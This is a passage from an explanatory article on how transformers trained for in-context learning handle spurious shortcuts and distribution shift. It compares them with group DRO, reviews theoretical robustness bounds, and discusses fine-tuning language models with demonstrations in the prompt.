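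This comparison gives the transformer an advantage, because group DRO trained each classifier only on the examples in one context, whereas the transformer had already trained on 2 million sequences from the same dataset, with group labels used to balance the queries. Harutyunyan and colleagues checked for memorisation on Waterbirds by applying a random rotation to the numbers representing each image at test time. Accuracy stayed the same, so the transformer probably had not memorised particular images, but it could still have learned something general about that dataset's shortcut. Sagawa's group reached 88.9% on CelebA with group DRO by training an image network on the full dataset. A developer who has all that data and only one task may do better to train a classifier directly.

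Two other results make the approach look less promising for language models. On MultiNLI, the only text dataset, the three methods effectively tied with 512 examples: the transformer with both changes scored 87.7%, ERM 87.6% and group DRO 87.2%. The transformer already scored 85.8% with two examples, so it was relying mostly on its weights. On CelebA, a larger network with 120 million parameters reached only 55.5%, and its results varied widely between training runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to settings they had tuned for the smaller network.

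### Shortcuts the model has not trained on

The transformer trained on Waterbirds could learn new tasks with no planted shortcut. Given 100 labelled images of two bird species, it told them apart with 99.7% accuracy. But when Harutyunyan and colleagues had it classify the backgrounds, with the type of bird as the shortcut, it scored 54.4% overall and 9.3% in the worst group. Even with balanced groups, it reached only 58.5%. It had apparently learned to ignore backgrounds rather than to detect whichever feature was spurious. On the version of Waterbirds with the added signal, its accuracy was 100% in the common groups and 0% in the rare groups.

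They then trained the model on many different shortcuts. They built 4 million sequences from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, using 191 categories of living things, with two categories in each sequence. In 10% of each category's examples, they replaced some of the 768 numbers representing the image with those of an image from the other category, choosing new positions to replace for every sequence. They also put group labels in the context and made a quarter of the queries repeats of earlier examples, to teach the model to refer back to them.

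On categories it had never trained on, this model classified 99.1% of the rare-group images correctly with 400 examples, about the same as group DRO. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 92.2% with 256 examples, compared with 89.8% for group DRO. But on the harder version of Waterbirds, it scored 2.3%, while group DRO scored 78.6%. It could handle the added signal up to about 40% of full strength.

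Varied training therefore taught the model something more general than ignoring one feature, but the model still failed on a shortcut much stronger than those in its training. Group DRO worked even with the stronger shortcut, because it measures each group's loss separately for every new task. Transformers trained on a few kinds of function are similarly limited on new kinds.

### What the theory guarantees

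Ma, Wang and Samworth explain when a pretrained model should cope with a change in the mix of tasks. For regression, they bound its error on the test tasks, beyond the unavoidable noise, by

4R √((χ² + 1) · ε) + 2 · (error of the ideal predictor)

R is a limit on the size of the true function's outputs. The ideal predictor is the one with the lowest average error on the pretraining tasks, and ε is how much worse the trained model does on those tasks. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much more common some tasks are in the test than in pretraining. Suppose one type of task makes up 5% of pretraining and all of the test. Then χ² + 1 is 1/0.05 = 20, and ε would have to be 20 times smaller to offset the shift. A larger model with more pretraining data can achieve that. If pretraining never included the task, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

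The second term shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows, in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β is the smoothness of the function and d is the number of inputs. With one input, ten times as many demonstrations cut this term by a factor of 6.3 when β is 2 and 7.7 when β is 4. The model therefore learns smoother functions faster, without being given their smoothness. Ma, Wang and Samworth also prove that no method could improve on this rate, even one designed for the test distribution. In their simulations, a GPT-2-style model had similar errors with and without a shift.

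They accept that fine-tuning may still help if the model is too small, the pretraining data are insufficient, the shift is large or the test includes tasks outside pretraining. These exceptions may cover many practical cases, and nobody can measure the χ² divergence between a language model's pretraining text and a user's task.

Developers can influence the divergence by choosing which tasks to include in pretraining. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare distributions that make extreme tasks very rare with heavy-tailed ones that include more of them. They bound the error in a model's estimate of the task after T examples. The main term is proportional to log(1/π(θ*))/T, where π(θ*) is how densely pretraining covered the true task. For a task 10 units from the center, the logarithm is roughly 100 under a bell curve of scale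 1 and about 9 under one of their heavy-tailed distributions. The model would therefore need about eleven times as many examples after bell-curve pretraining to get the same guarantee.

A model trained on a heavy-tailed distribution of tasks needs more training tasks before it handles new ones reliably. In Azizian and Hasan's linear regression experiments, when the supply of training tasks was unlimited, the bell curve did best under small shifts and heavy tails did best under large ones. With few training tasks, heavy tails lost their advantage. Choosing a heavy-tailed distribution resembles reweighting, except that it gives more weight to rare tasks instead of rare examples. The experiments suggest that this works only when the developer has many different rare tasks to include.

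A third theory links robustness to model size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study one layer of linear attention on linear regression and bound the extra error caused by the worst shift of size ρ. The bound is C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N, plus a small remainder, where d is the number of inputs, m is the size of each attention head, N is the number of demonstrations, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. When the first term dominates, a model with heads four times as large can tolerate about twice the shift for the same bound on extra error.

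The dependence on m comes from an assumption that larger heads make the model less sensitive to changes in the task. The proof treats the model's answers as those of ridge regression, whose formula does not contain m. The theorem therefore shows what follows from the assumption, but not why larger models would be less sensitive.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some demonstrations. They measured the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share rose from 44% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 59% for one with 3 billion. With four demonstrations, the 3-billion model did slightly better than the 7-billion one. Models that scored below 70% with correct labels showed almost no robustness at any size.

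Models can score higher on this test by ignoring their demonstrations. When half the labels are wrong, the demonstrations no longer show which label is which, so a model that still scores 70% must be using what it learned in pretraining. Jerry Wei's group found that larger models were more likely to follow reversed labels, which counts as a weakness on this test but also suggests that they learn more from the prompt.

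A more important limit is that all three theories assume the demonstrations and the query in each prompt come from the same task, even when the test tasks differ from the pretraining tasks. None of them covers a prompt in which a shortcut fits the demonstrations but fails on the query, the case Harutyunyan and colleagues trained for.

### Fine-tuning language models with demonstrations in the prompt

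The best evidence from real language models comes from *Contrast Matters*, which fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate, write database queries and turn requests into structured commands. Training prompts for translation contained up to five demonstrations. The models trained with random demonstrations gained little from relevant ones, probably for the same reason that the plain Waterbirds transformer ignored its context: the task was always the same, so random examples added little to what the weights already held. When the test prompt included a close match to the query, these models did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations.

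To measure the copying that came from training only on similar demonstrations, the experimenters shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that a model that copied indiscriminately would give itself away. The mixture that corrected both problems combined several kinds of training prompt:

- Some contain only random demonstrations.
- Some contain the demonstrations most similar to the query.
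- Some contain one demonstration chosen for its similarity, among random ones.
- In a share of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the query with its correct answer replaces one demonstration.

The exact proportions mattered little within the range tested. Leaving out the paraphrases lowered accuracy when the test prompt contained a very close match, and leaving out the similar demonstrations lowered it when the prompt's examples were only moderately related. Models trained on the full mixture performed competitively or better at every level of similarity, including on translations from specialised fields such as law and religion.

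The experiments show that fine-tuning can change how a language model of useful size responds to its prompt, but they tested robustness in a narrower sense than the work on shortcuts. They did not insert a spurious feature or measure worst-group accuracy, and a model that uses relevant demonstrations well could still follow a shortcut in them.

### Small models, and users who cannot retrain large ones

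Critics can object that most of this evidence comes from small transformers trained on image features or linear functions, and that the larger network on CelebA did worse. Unlike these training sequences, ordinary pretraining text is not arranged as labelled demonstrations followed by queries from balanced groups, and nobody has marked the spurious features in it. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoided that problem by creating the shortcuts themselves, but this prepares a model only for the kinds of shortcut someone thought to create.

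These are good reasons to doubt that the gains on CelebA would carry over to a large language model. They don't show that the approach would fail, because none of these studies trained a language model on prompts with planted shortcuts and balanced queries. The approach might even suit language models better, since the labelled text tasks available to developers are far more varied than the pairs of categories from iNaturalist.

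The objection that users can't redo pretraining is weaker, because this kind of training can be done after pretraining. The models in *Contrast Matters* were already pretrained, and anyone with an open model and suitable hardware could fine-tune it on a mixture of prompts in the same way. Users of a closed model depend on its developer to do this, but the developer would need to do it only once for all of them, whereas group DRO requires a separate training run, with labelled groups, for each task.

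Users who can train a model still have to choose between training it to learn from prompts and training it directly on their task. For one fixed task with a known shortcut and plenty of labelled data, group DRO is simpler and has better evidence behind it. In-context training makes more sense when one model has to serve many tasks, or when new labelled examples keep arriving after training.
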